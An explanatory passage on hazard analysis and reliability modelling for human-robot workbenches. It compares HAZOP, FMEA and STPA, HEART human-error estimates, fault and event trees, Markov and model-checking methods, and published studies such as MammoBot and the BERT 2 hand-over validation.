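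Misuse is a borderline case of human error. Xiao and colleagues define human error as unintentional, which would exclude taping over the light. But a designer who excluded it would miss a fairly likely way for the worker to lose the signal. The tape is also good evidence that the light is too bright.

### Putting one step through three methods

A team that only brainstorms will mostly list failures its members have seen before. Engineers have several procedures for finding the others. The workbench step "the light turns white and the arm carries the part to the bin" shows how three of them differ.

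A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what is supposed to happen. The team takes each intended behaviour and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to find possible deviations. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, used a variant for computer-based systems called SHARD, which has five guide words. Applied to the light, they give:

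| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The light stays off | The worker relies on habit and reaches |
| Commission | The light turns white before a hand-over | The worker keeps their hands back, and the arm waits |
| Early | The light turns white during the previous hand-over | The worker lets go of a part they should be taking |
| Late | The light turns white after the arm has set off | The worker is already reaching |
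| Value | The light turns blue | The worker reaches into the arm's path |

A team using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts by listing each part, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. Many teams also score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. A light that sticks on blue might get 8 for severity, 2 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, for a product of 144. A worn gripper pad that drops parts might get 3, 7 and 2, for a product of 42. The stuck light deserves attention first, even though it is rarer. But the scores are only ranks, so 144 does not mean that the light is 3.4 times as risky as the pad.

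System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is based on the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works. The team treats the worker and the arm's software as controllers that act on feedback. For each action that either can take, the team asks when it would be unsafe to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time or continue it for too long. When the worker reaches for the part, for example, the unsafe cases include reaching during a bin trip and leaving a hand in the arm's path afterwards.

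The team then looks for causes in the feedback and in what the worker believes. The worker may be leaning over a pump and unable to see the light, or may have come to believe that the arm always hands over the part. The team uses these causes to set a design constraint, for example that the arm must not pass the worker's side of the bench on a bin trip while a hand is moving forward.

| Problem | HAZOP | FMEA | STPA |
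|---|---|---|---|
| The light sticks on blue | Found under "value" | Found, with the physical cause | Found as misleading feedback |
| A gripper pad wears out | Found only as the cause of a dropped part | Found | Found only as a possible cause |
| Slow software changes the light late | Found under "late" | Found if the team lists software as a part | Found as delayed feedback |
| The worker reaches out of habit although the light works | Found only if the team applies the guide words to the worker too | Missed | Found |
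| The arm and the worker keep adjusting to each other | Probably missed | Missed | Found if the team analyses both controllers together |

If there is time for only one of the three methods, STPA is the best choice for the human-robot system. FMEA is still worth doing for the hardware, because it identifies failures such as a worn gripper pad. The results of all three depend on who does the analysis, and none of them produces a probability.

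### A robot that holds patients for an X-ray

Stefanakos and colleagues used two of these methods on MammoBot, a two-armed robot they are developing for breast screening. Some people with reduced upper-body strength can't hold the awkward positions that mammography requires. Staff can't hold the patient during the exposure because of the radiation, so the robot would. It follows the patient's posture with thermal sensors and measures the force it applies.

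The team first drew the whole procedure as a diagram, with help from radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with limited mobility. The procedure has eight main steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient, with decisions such as "Patient OK?" in between. The team wrote 19 requirements from this diagram. They then applied the SHARD guide words to every step and decision, except where a word made no sense, such as "early" for some purely logical checks. For each deviation they recorded causes, effects, ways of detecting it, a recommendation and a hazard level.

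The resulting table lists 77 deviations. The team rated 33 of them "high", which means a credible path to consequences such as patient harm, unsafe motion or unintended radiation. Seven of the 12 deviations in which something happens too early are rated high, and one example is moving the arms before the patient is ready. Of the 14 in which something happens too late, 10 are rated only an "annoyance". The only two late deviations rated high are delayed responses to a fault and to a request to stop.

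The same pattern probably holds at the workbench. A late start wastes a second, but an arm that starts moving before the worker's hands are clear can hit them. When the worker presses stop, though, any delay is dangerous.

The team used STPA only for actions by people. They found 35 unsafe ones and rated 19 of them high. Radiographers might approve a motion plan without checking its safety margins, or trigger the X-ray before the patient is steady. Patients might move unexpectedly, or not say that they are in pain. The team also listed seven common errors that could occur at any step:

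- missing a step
- receiving unclear feedback
- misreading a status indicator
- acting too early or too late
- trusting the automation too much
- being physically or mentally unable to respond
- misinterpreting an instruction

Unclear feedback is a fault in the system, but it appears on a list of user errors, which shows how hard it is to separate the two.

The team then tightened the 19 requirements and added eight more. The robot originally had to respond to a radiographer's command in under a second. It must now first confirm that start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready. The X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. After any interruption, the system must recheck the posture, the planned path and the patient's readiness. A request to stop travels through its own high-priority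 channel, so a frozen screen can't block it.

Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many hazards come from bad timing, premature actions and misread signals, without any component failing. Their examples support this, but the STPA deliberately left out technical faults, which partly explains the number of such hazards. They also write that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. This is plausible, but they did not test it by having separate teams use each method alone.

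The team acknowledges that the analysis rests on a modelled procedure and expert opinion, with no observations from a clinic. The hazard levels rank how bad an outcome would be, but nobody has estimated how often it would happen. The team names alert fatigue as a reason radiographers might skip a warning, and the extra confirmations may add to it, because a radiographer who has to confirm everything may stop reading what they confirm.

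### Rates from the field

The simplest way to estimate how often a robot fails is to divide its operating time by the number of failures, which gives the mean time between failures. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, gathered 44 representative failures from 13 studies of ground robots and found a mean time of between 6 and 20 hours. The range is wide because the result depends on what counts as a failure. Among the human failures, slips were more common than mistakes. The robots are now over twenty years old, so the numbers are of little use for a modern robot arm, but estimates still depend on how failure is defined.

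It is just as visible in recent data on Sentry, an underwater robot for deep-sea research. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed reports on 445 of its deployments:

| Outcome | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
| Aborted the mission | 24 | 5.4% |

Over about 5,400 hours of operation, there was one troubled deployment for every 28 hours and one aborted mission for every 225 hours. The rate of aborted missions is the one needed to predict whether the robot will come back with its data, while the rate of troubled deployments is needed to predict what it will do on the way. The latter may understate how often problems occur, because a single deployment can contain several.

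Thierauf and Scheutz had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, classify the written reports. The models agreed on 264 of 387 classifications, and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand. Whenever the models disagreed about whether a mission had failed, GPT-4o had classified a problem as a failure and Claude had recorded that the mission succeeded despite it. The researchers report that hardware, software, the environment and people each caused a material share of the failures and that none caused a majority, but they don't give the shares.

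For the workbench, a rate per movement is more useful than a rate per hour, because a person can misread the arm, or the arm can drop a part, on each movement. If the arm drops 12 parts in 20 shifts (an invented figure) and makes 1,440 movements per shift, it drops 12 parts in 28,800 movements, or about one in 2,400.

Field data are weakest on silent failures, because people can report only what they notice. Honig, Bartal and colleagues, in *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn About Domestic Robot Failures*, sorted 10,072 Amazon reviews of small household robots into twelve types of failure. They found sources and types that earlier lists had overlooked, so reviews are a good way to extend a list. But field data often omit the number of robots in use, and without it complaint counts can't give a failure rate, because a popular robot may draw as many complaints as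 an unreliable one.

### Causing faults on purpose

Waiting for rare failures takes too long. To show with 95% confidence that the light sticks less than once in 100,000 movements, the plant would need about 300,000 movements, or 208 shifts, without the light sticking. Engineers can find out sooner how the system responds to faults by causing them deliberately, which is called fault injection. They might disconnect the light, freeze the camera image, delay a message or put a smear on the lens.

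This shows how often the robot detects a fault, but not how often the fault occurs. The two figures together give the rate of silent failures:

silent failures = faults × (1 − share detected)

Suppose engineers make the light stick 200 times and the controller detects it 190 times, or 95%. If field data from the light's supplier suggest that it sticks once in 10,000 movements, announced failures will occur about once in 10,500 movements and silent ones once in 200,000. The calculation assumes that the staged faults resemble real ones. If the engineers only pulled out the plug, and real lights usually stick because of a software delay, the 95% may be far too high.

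### Putting a number on a misreading

Engineers can't inject a human error in the same way, but they can create conditions that encourage one. In human reliability analysis, they estimate the probability that a person will make an error in a given task. Xiao and colleagues describe this analysis as a core part of risk analysis in fields such as nuclear power, and name two established techniques, THERP and CREAM. HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is simpler.

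In HEART, the assessor first chooses the general type of task, which comes with a basic error probability. The assessor then identifies conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum factor, which applies in full only in the worst case, so the assessor also judges how much of its effect is present, from 0 to 1:

error probability = basic probability × ((maximum factor − 1) × share present + 1)

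Reading the arm's next action is a routine, rapid and well-practised task, for which the value usually quoted from HEART's tables is 0.02. The factor usually quoted for too little time to notice and correct an error is 11. An assessor should check both against the original tables before relying on them. Suppose the assessor judges that 0.15 of the full time pressure is present at the bench. The probability that the worker misreads a given movement is then:

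0.02 × ((11 − 1) × 0.15 + 1) = 0.02 × 2.5 = 0.05

The assessor multiplies by another term for each additional condition of this kind. For example, if ambiguous feedback had a maximum factor of 4 and a share of 0.2, its term would be 1.6 and the result would rise to 0.08.

### How much evidence is in the 0.05?

The error probability of 0.05 is based on very little evidence about this workbench. The basic probability and the factor come from a general table, and the 0.15 share is one person's judgement. An assessor who chose a share of 0.05 would get an error probability of 0.03, and one who chose 0.4 would get 0.10. Xiao and colleagues list scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations. The formula also leaves out the worker's habit of expecting a hand-over.

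Xiao and colleagues cite estimates that human failure is responsible for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry. These often-quoted figures can't be used as error rates, because they measure the share of accidents that involved an error, not how many actions went wrong. Xiao and colleagues also warn that the label "human error" can hide why a system fails.

Leaving the worker out of the calculation would arguably be worse, because it amounts to giving misreadings a probability of zero. This is a good reason to include some number, but not to trust this particular one. One can also defend HEART as a way of comparing designs. If an earlier signal removed the time pressure, the estimate would fall from 0.05 to 0.02, so the assessor can see that the signal is worth trying, although the size of that improvement depends on the same 0.15.

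The best defence of the 0.05 estimate is that the plant can soon replace it. If the worker misread 5% of movements, they would make 72 misreadings per shift, or about one every seven minutes. Many would be harmless, as when the worker keeps their hands back during a hand-over, but a few hours of video would show their hands repeatedly in the wrong place. If this happened only twice in a shift, 0.05 would be much too high, unless most misreadings never showed in the worker's movements.

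Engineers can combine the estimate with such observations, for example by treating the 0.05 as one misreading already seen in 20 movements. If they then watch 200 movements and see four misreadings, the new estimate is (1 + 4)/(20 + 200), or 0.023. After a few thousand movements, the original estimate hardly affects the result. As in the forecasting test, they should count hand-overs and bin trips separately.

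This defence fails for very rare errors, because collecting enough data would take years. For these errors, the assessor should report a range for the rate, and the designer should choose measures that work at both ends of it.

### Do people cope better with a failure they have seen before?

A failure rate doesn't measure whether people can predict the failures. If an arm drops every tenth part in the same way, the worker can learn to hold a hand under the part, but the worker can learn much less if the arm fails equally often in ten different ways. Tabatabaei and colleagues compared repeated and varied failures in an experiment with 54 people, none of whom had worked with robots before.

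Each participant solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot called TIAGo. The robot placed four of the seven pieces and the participant placed three. The robot made no mistakes in puzzles 1, 3 and 5, and failed on purpose once in each of puzzles 2, 4 and 6. There were three types of failure:

- Freezing: the robot stopped for 15 seconds while holding its second piece.
- Planning: it put its third piece, a triangle, where the parallelogram belonged.
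- Grasping: it didn't close its gripper fully on its fourth piece, and carried on as if it were holding it.

Eighteen participants saw the same type of failure three times, with six people for each type. The other 36 saw each type once. Every participant experienced three levels of robot awareness, one per failure. With no awareness, the robot carried on without comment. With partial awareness, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any fixes needed. With full awareness, it explained the failure, apologised and corrected planning and grasping failures itself.

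After puzzles 1, 2, 4 and 6, participants rated their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale and its intelligence on a five-point scale. Average trust fell from 6.66 before any failure to 5.69 after the first failure, and average rated intelligence fell from 4.67 to 4.19. The table gives the main comparisons, where p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

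| Comparison | Trust | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Varied or repeated failures, overall | No significant difference (χ² = 0.85, p = 0.36) | No significant difference (χ² = 1.47, p = 0.23) |
| The same, after the second failure | No significant difference (z = −0.85, p = 0.39) | Lower with varied failures (z = −1.97, p < 0.05) |
| The same, after the third failure | No significant difference (z = −0.87, p = 0.38) | No significant difference (z = −0.20, p = 0.84) |
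| Grasping: partial awareness or none | Higher with partial (p < 0.001) | Higher with partial (p < 0.01) |
| Grasping: full awareness or none | Higher with full (p < 0.001) | Higher with full (p < 0.001) |
| Planning: partial awareness or none | Higher with partial (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.06) |
| Planning: full awareness or none | Higher with full (p < 0.001) | Higher with full (p < 0.001) |
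| Freezing: any two levels of awareness | No significant difference (all p > 0.18) | No significant difference (all p > 0.34) |

The evidence that varied failures are worse is weak. Tabatabaei and colleagues write in their abstract that varied failures reduced trust and perceived intelligence more than repeated ones did. But the difference in trust was not significant at any point, and the difference in perceived intelligence appeared only after the second failure. The effect of variety also did not change significantly between the second and third failures (χ² = 2.71, p = 0.10). Only 18 people saw repeated failures, so the experiment could have missed a real effect and doesn't show that variety is harmless.

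The results on awareness are much stronger. The effect of awareness depended on the type of failure, for both trust (χ² = 35.17, p < 0.001) and intelligence (χ² = 17.71, p < 0.01). When the robot placed a piece wrongly or carried on with an empty gripper, people rated it higher if it acknowledged the problem (an announced failure, in the terms used for the workbench) than if it did not (a silent failure). Full awareness was not significantly better than partial awareness. One participant wrote about the silent robot, "I was very lost and unsure whether to help or not". Another saw the wrongly placed piece and thought they had misread the puzzle themselves.

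However, the aware robot always apologised, and it either asked for help or, after planning and grasping failures, fixed the problem. So the experiment can't separate the value of awareness from the value of an apology or a repair.

An announcement made no significant difference when the robot froze. Participants who saw all three types of failure ranked freezing as less severe than the other two, and one described it as "processing time". Tabatabaei and colleagues write in their discussion that announcing a freeze reduced trust and perceived intelligence, but their tests don't support this.

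More severe failures lowered trust (χ² = 53.27, p < 0.001) and perceived intelligence (χ² = 39.63, p < 0.001). The severity of the previous failure also affected trust (χ² = 5.93, p < 0.05), but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to its discussion, trust falls further when the previous failure was mild, while according to its conclusion, severe earlier failures do lasting harm. The researchers argue that a severe failure after a mild one is especially damaging, but the test for that combination was not significant (χ² = 1.70, p = 0.19).

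Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that a repeated failure may be easier to accept because people know what to expect. But they measured trust and perceived intelligence, and did not ask anyone to predict the robot's behaviour. Someone who has twice watched the robot miss its fourth piece may trust it less but still know when to step in.

The design would have suited a forecasting test well, because each type of failure always happened on the same piece and only in every second puzzle. Before puzzle 6, the researchers could have asked participants whether the robot would fail, how, and on which piece. People who had seen the same failure twice should find this easier than people who had seen two different ones, and their answers would show whether they did.

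## Calculating the predictability of the whole human-robot system

Engineers can combine estimates of how often the robot arm fails and how often the worker misreads it to calculate how predictable the whole system is. This is roughly what Parliament wanted when it told designers to analyse the human-robot system. Engineers need at least two results, how often the workbench runs as expected and how dangerous it is when it doesn't, because a bench that is predictable nearly all day can still be dangerous in the few remaining cycles.

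### Expected cycles and conflicts

A cycle at the workbench is the handling of one part. An expected cycle goes as both the worker and the designer expected, meaning that the arm works and the worker reads its next action correctly and then moves as intended. A conflict is a dangerous surprise, defined here as a silent failure that the worker misreads. A conflict does not always injure the worker, because the arm may still stop in time.

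Suppose that in each cycle the arm has no fault with probability 0.98, an announced failure with probability 0.015 and a silent failure with probability 0.005. The worker reads the arm correctly with probability 0.95 (one minus the HEART error estimate of 0.05) and acts as intended with probability 0.99. All these numbers are invented. Silent failures are a thousand times as common here as the undetected stuck light in the earlier example, because the 0.005 covers every kind of silent failure.

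The probability of an expected cycle is:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.922

If the bench handles 400 parts in a shift (a slower job than the earlier one with 1,440 movements), about 31 cycles go otherwise.

| What happens in the cycle | Probability | Cycles per shift |
|---|---|---|
| No fault, and the worker reads and acts correctly | 0.9217 | 368.7 |
| No fault, but the worker misreads the arm | 0.0490 | 19.6 |
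| No fault, but the worker makes a slip | 0.0093 | 3.7 |
| Announced failure | 0.0150 | 6.0 |
| Silent failure that the worker reads correctly | 0.0048 | 1.9 |
| Silent failure that the worker misreads (a conflict) | 0.0003 | 0.1 |

In nearly two thirds of the unexpected cycles, the arm is working properly but a person misreads it. To make shifts smoother, a plant should therefore improve the signals before buying a more reliable gripper.

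Whether an announced failure should count as unexpected is debatable. The worker didn't expect the arm to stop, but knows what will happen once it has stopped and flashed red. If a stop counts as expected whenever the worker interprets and handles it correctly, the probability rises to 0.936 and the number of unexpected cycles falls to 26. Either definition is acceptable if the assessor states it and uses it for every design.

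### When one failure makes another more likely

The 0.1 conflicts per shift, or one every ten shifts, come from multiplying 0.005 by 0.05. That is correct only if the worker misreads the arm no more often during a silent failure than at other times. In general:

P(conflict) = P(silent failure) × P(misreading | silent failure)

Suppose the light still shows the old plan during silent failures. The failure will then cause a worker who trusts the light to misread the arm. If the probability of misreading rises to 0.40 in these cycles, there are 0.005 × 0.40 × 400 = 0.8 conflicts per shift, eight times as many.

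An ordinary test of a few hundred movements would not reveal the difference, because silent failures are so rare that they raise the worker's average misreading rate only from 0.050 to 0.052. The assessor has to stage silent failures and measure the misreading rate during them.

Without such a test, the two separate rates give only a range for conflicts per shift, from 0 if the worker misreads none of the silent failures to 2 if the worker misreads all of them.

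Two failures can also be correlated because something else causes both. Suppose low sun falls on the bench in a tenth of the cycles, dazzling the camera and washing out the light. In those cycles, the probability of a silent failure is 0.03 and that of a misreading is 0.30. In the rest, the probabilities are about 0.0022 and 0.022. The averages are still 0.005 and 0.05, and neither failure causes the other, but there are now 0.38 conflicts per shift instead of 0.1, so a window blind might improve safety more than a better camera would.

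The designer can use the 0.8 to compare remedies:

| Change | Conflicts per shift | Probability of an expected cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.922 |
| Halve the silent failures | 0.40 | 0.924 |
| Turn four fifths of the silent failures into announced stops | 0.16 | 0.922 |

Announcing the failures is the better remedy here, although it doesn't change the probability of an expected cycle, so a buyer who compared arms on that probability alone would see no benefit. The table assumes that the new detector never stops the arm unnecessarily. False alarms in 1% of cycles would add about four unexpected cycles per shift, which is probably acceptable if it avoids two conflicts every three shifts.

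### Event trees and fault trees

The table of six outcomes is an event tree written out in rows. The analyst begins with an event, here the start of a cycle, and adds branches wherever more than one thing can happen next. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path, each conditional on what came before. Event trees suit short sequences in which order matters.

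In a fault tree, the analyst starts with the unwanted outcome and works back to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it have to occur, and an OR gate means one is enough. Suppose the unwanted outcome is that the arm hits the worker's hand. This requires a conflict AND a failure of the protective stop. The stop fails if the camera misses the hand (0.01) OR the brake is too slow (0.001), so its probability of failure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.011. With 0.8 conflicts per shift, the arm would hit a hand about once in 114 shifts.

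The AND gate calculation again assumes that the two failures are independent. If a frozen camera image causes half of the conflicts and the protective stop relies on the same image, the stop also fails in those cases, and the arm hits a hand in about two shifts out of five. Drawing the fault tree helps because the analyst can see a camera under both branches and check whether it is the same one.

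### Markov models and worst-case choices

Trees are poorly suited to repetition. A light that sticks may stay stuck for several cycles, and a tree covering a whole shift would have far too many branches. In a Markov model, engineers instead list the system's possible states and give the probability of moving from each state to every other. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state.

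Suppose the light sticks with probability 0.001 per cycle, and someone notices and frees a stuck light with probability 0.2 per cycle. It then stays stuck for five cycles on average and is stuck in about 0.5% of all cycles, the same share as before, but the failures now come in clusters. If silent failures were independent from cycle to cycle, 87% of shifts would contain at least one. With the sticking light, only 33% do, but the worker in such a shift is likely to meet several in a row.

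Because the next step in the model depends only on the present state, that state has to include anything the worker remembers. To represent the worker's habit of reaching after a long run of hand-overs, the engineer must add a counter for the length of the run. A counter from 0 to 10 makes the model up to eleven times as large.

A Markov model needs a probability for every step, even those nobody can estimate. In a Markov decision process, engineers can leave some steps as open choices and compute the highest and lowest probability of an event across all possible choices. For example, the worker might rely on the light and misread 60% of silent failures, or watch the arm's motion and misread 10%. The figure of 0.40 for misreading a silent failure would be right if the worker relied on the light 60% of the time, but the plant's engineers may not know how often the worker does so.

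Model checkers are programs that do this calculation. Engineers write the question in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In probabilistic computation tree logic, a question about the bench might be:

```
Pmax=? [ F<=400 "conflict" ]
```

Here F means "at some point in the future", "<=400" limits this to 400 steps of one cycle each, and "Pmax=?" returns the highest probability over all the worker's possible choices. If silent failures occur independently, the highest probability is 0.70, for a worker who always relies on the light, and the lowest is 0.18, for one who always watches the motion. Using the single figure of 0.40 gives a probability of 0.55. A plant could also set a limit, such as `P<=0.05 [ F<=400 "conflict" ]`, and get a result of true or false. The workbench exceeds this limit however the worker behaves.

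A worst-case calculation can be too pessimistic. The software usually lets each choice depend on the whole state, including facts hidden from the worker, such as whether the light has stuck. The modelled worker can therefore choose the wrong cue at exactly the wrong moment every time, which no real worker could do. This error is tolerable when calculating a limit on harm, but it could make a decent design look hopeless.

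In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016) built a Markov decision process from an established model of human behaviour, deliberately leaving part of that behaviour unspecified. They then added the robot and treated the human and robot as players in a game, so the software could choose the robot's best policy as well as check it.

### Sampling runs instead of checking every one

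An ordinary model checker must account for every reachable state. A statistical model checker instead simulates many runs of the model, counts those in which a given event occurs, and estimates the event's probability with a margin of error. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used this method to ease the problem of too many states in a model that included human physiology as well as the robot.

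The number of runs needed depends on the margin of error, not on the size of the model. By a standard bound, 738 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.001 takes about 1.8 million runs. The method therefore works well for checking whether a job usually succeeds, but poorly for estimating the risk of rare accidents. An estimated accident probability of 0.01 with a margin of 0.05 is consistent with anything from no accidents to one in every 17 runs.

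### Which operator errors can do harm

Some of the most detailed models of people in robot cells contain no probabilities. *Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2019) extends SAFER-HRC, a method in which engineers describe the layout, robot, operator, task and hazards as logical formulas. The software searches for a sequence of events in which the risk is high and no protective measure brings it down within a set time. If it finds one, it returns the sequence step by step.

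The extension lets the simulated operator make three kinds of error. Errors of timing include repeating an action, leaving it out, starting or ending it too early, delaying it, and doing something from another task. Errors of place occur when the operator stands somewhere the instructions don't allow, or puts something where they don't allow it. Errors of execution occur when the operator does the right thing at the right time and place, but badly.

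The definitions are exact enough to compute with. For example, an action counts as omitted if it has been ready for at least a set waiting time and the operator never starts it. If the operator starts it after the waiting time, the action is delayed. At the workbench, the designer would have to decide how many seconds a part can hang in the air before the worker counts as late, and it is useful to have to make that decision.

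Askarpour and colleagues tried the method on two real applications. In one, an arm loads workpieces onto a pallet and an operator screws them down. In the other, a mobile robot shares an aisle and several stations with two operators, and the model divides the floor into 23 regions with three height layers each. Each analysis took between 320 and 480 seconds on a desktop computer.

In one of the sequences found, an operator stops the robot to inspect a pallet but signals it to resume before doing so. The error occurs at time step 3, and the robot could hit the operator's head or arms at step 8. In another, the operator inspects a workpiece a second time while the arm is pulling back, and could be trapped. Limits on speed and force kept the risk of contact low in both. To prevent the arm from hitting the operator's head, a designer needs the five-step history, whereas an analyst with a list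 of hazards might well have written down only "arm hits head".

The search covered 40 time steps in one application and 60 in the other, so it would miss any accident that takes longer to develop. The experiments also allowed the operator at most four errors in a task of about twenty actions, a limit Askarpour and colleagues considered reasonable for an average operator. With a misreading rate of 0.05, a worker would make more than four errors in only about one task in 400. But if the light were stuck throughout and the rate were 0.40, 95% of tasks would contain more than four errors, and the search would exclude them.

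The method shows that an error can lead to harm but doesn't estimate how often it will. This can be an advantage because engineers don't have to invent error rates. *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification* (Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues, 2018) presents this kind of analysis as a way to automate traditional risk assessment while staying compatible with the standards. But a plant with forty possible accident sequences and a budget for fixing ten has to rank them, which requires at least rough probabilities. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) describes one way to add these to a formal analysis.

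### How often the job succeeds when people err

*Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, 2023) uses probabilities to analyse a robot that escorts patients and fetches supplies in a hospital. The model includes each person's fatigue, which rises and falls continuously, and the robot's battery. The modelled people can ignore the robot's instructions, act on a whim, take too long, drop a safety precaution too soon or have a medical accident.

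Checking every combination of error rates would have taken too long, so the researchers defined nine profiles, such as "inattentive" and "busy", and changed one person's profile at a time. In the simplest scenario, the robot leads a patient to the waiting room, helps a doctor fetch tools and brings the patient to treatment. When everyone had the normal profile, the robot had about an 80% probability of finishing within 700 seconds. This fell to 55% when the patient was inattentive and to 25% when the patient was prone to medical accidents.

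The effect of the same profile varied greatly between jobs. An inexperienced doctor, who tends to drop safety precautions too soon, made no difference in the simplest scenario. The doctor walks ahead at 1.4 metres per second and the robot follows at only 0.26, so the two are rarely close enough to need the precaution. In an emergency scenario where doctor and robot work side by side, the same profile cut the probability of success by more than 70%. A general table of error rates, like the one behind the workbench's 0.05, can't account for this because the effect of an error depends on the task.

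The complete analysis took 67 to 134 minutes per scenario, and each estimate has a margin of 0.05. "Success" means completing the job in time, so a low success figure may reflect delay rather than danger.

Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the error rates arbitrarily, for lack of data. They argue that this has limited consequences because they wanted to show how the analysis supports design, not to predict what happens in a hospital. This is a fair defence of the method, but the ranking of errors still depends on the chosen rates. If the "critical" profile raises the chance of an accident tenfold and the "inattentive" one only doubles the chance of ignoring an instruction, accidents will look more important whether or not they are.

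### Letting software select the safety response

Engineers can also have software select the safety controller's responses. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, did this for a welding cell at a British company, where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder work on the same parts. The existing cell made an emergency stop whenever someone came too close. The researchers wanted a controller that could also slow the robot, limit its force or switch it to a safer activity, and then resume work.

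They modelled the cell as a Markov decision process. In the model, the operator has a 10% chance of entering the cell while the machines are running, the range finder misses this 5% of the time, and an unhandled danger leads to an accident 20% of the time. They then used the software to find the best controllers under different criteria, adding critical events to the model one at a time.

For each controller, they calculated "accident freedom", the probability of getting from a dangerous state back to a safe one without an accident. The table gives the average over all dangerous states.

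| Critical events in the model | States | Transitions | Accident freedom, selected for productivity | Accident freedom, selected for the controller's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 322 | 1,031 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 930 | 3,483 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1,088 | 3,865 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 7,675 | 33,322 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 21,281 | 98,694 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 21,965 | 100,133 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
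| 7 | 21,670 | 102,263 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

In all four models where selecting for productivity gave an average below 1, at least one dangerous state was certain to lead to an accident. Only the selection criterion had changed. A manufacturer setting up this kind of search has to include safety in the criterion, because the software does not include it automatically.

The perfect scores in the last column deserve some suspicion. Gleirscher and Calinescu explain that selecting on the controller's own actions avoids cases where the controller and operator act at the same time, and that a controller is usually much faster than a person. That may hold when someone walks into a welding cell, but the controller has much less time when a hand is already next to the workbench arm. The selected policy also fixes what the operator does, so the guarantee covers only an operator who behaves that way. Gleirscher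 and Calinescu had no industrial data, called their probabilities best guesses, and had not yet tried the controller in the real cell.

### Checking the model against a real hand-over

The best evidence on how such calculations fail comes from *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016), which studies a task very like the workbench's. A humanoid robot, BERT 2, hands a table leg to a person and lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, is pulling on it and has a hand on it. The researchers estimated how often the hand-over succeeds using a model checker, a physics simulation that ran the robot's real code, and experiments with people.

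The first version of the model gave a success rate of almost exactly 100%. The simulation gave 80%, because the robot dropped the object in a fifth of the runs, which the model did not include as a possibility. The simulation overestimated this problem, as the real robot dropped the object only three times in 100 trials without people. Then ten volunteers each took the object ten times, and 88 of the 100 hand-overs succeeded. In the other 12, the robot lost its grip twice, failed seven times to detect the person's pull and failed three times to locate the hand.

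The researchers corrected the model one step at a time:

| Version of the model | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed accuracy of 95% for each sensor | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor accuracy | 99.9995% |
| One reading per sensor in each hand-over | 90.0% |
| Grip failures added | 88.2% |
| A software crash added | 88.0% |

Replacing the guessed rates with measured ones changed almost nothing, because the error was in the model's structure. The model let each sensor take repeated readings for up to 100 seconds, each with a fresh chance of success, so all three would eventually be right at the same time. In the experiments, a person who pulled too gently generally kept doing so. Once the model treated a sensor's failure as lasting for the whole hand-over, the predicted success rate fell by ten percentage points.

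The software crash happened once in 500 simulation runs and never in the 100 trials with people. Nobody had listed it as a possible failure.

After the corrections, the model gave a success rate of 88.0%, the retuned simulation 87.8% and the experiment 88.0%. Webster and colleagues report an average of 87.9% ± 0.1% and greater confidence in the result. The agreement shows that the listed failures account for the observed rate, but the three results are not independent, because the researchers had set the failure rates in the model and the simulation to match the experiment. The ±0.1% measures how closely the methods agree. With 88 successes in 100 trials, the true rate could easily lie between 80% and 93%. That is still enough to conclude that the robot misses the 95% target the researchers had set for a factory.

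One of the proofs is also weaker than it looks. The model checker confirmed with a probability of 1 that the robot never releases the object to a person who isn't ready, but the simulated person was always ready, and the sensors never wrongly reported that someone was. The researchers had set this false alarm rate to zero because they had seen no false alarms in the experiments, where every volunteer was ready too. Neither the proof nor the experiments tested the property that matters most to a worker who might have the part dropped on their fingers.

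The final model had 15,623 states and took about a minute to build. None of the checks took longer than another minute.

### Varying the inputs

Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the assessor should find out which ones affect the result most. In the simplest sensitivity analysis, the assessor changes one input at a time over a plausible range and recalculates. The ranges for the workbench are invented.

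| Input | Range | Unexpected cycles per shift | Conflicts per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs at their original values | | 31 | 0.8 |
| Silent failures | 0.002 to 0.010 | 30 to 33 | 0.32 to 1.6 |
| Misreading during a silent failure | 0.05 to 0.80 | 31 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
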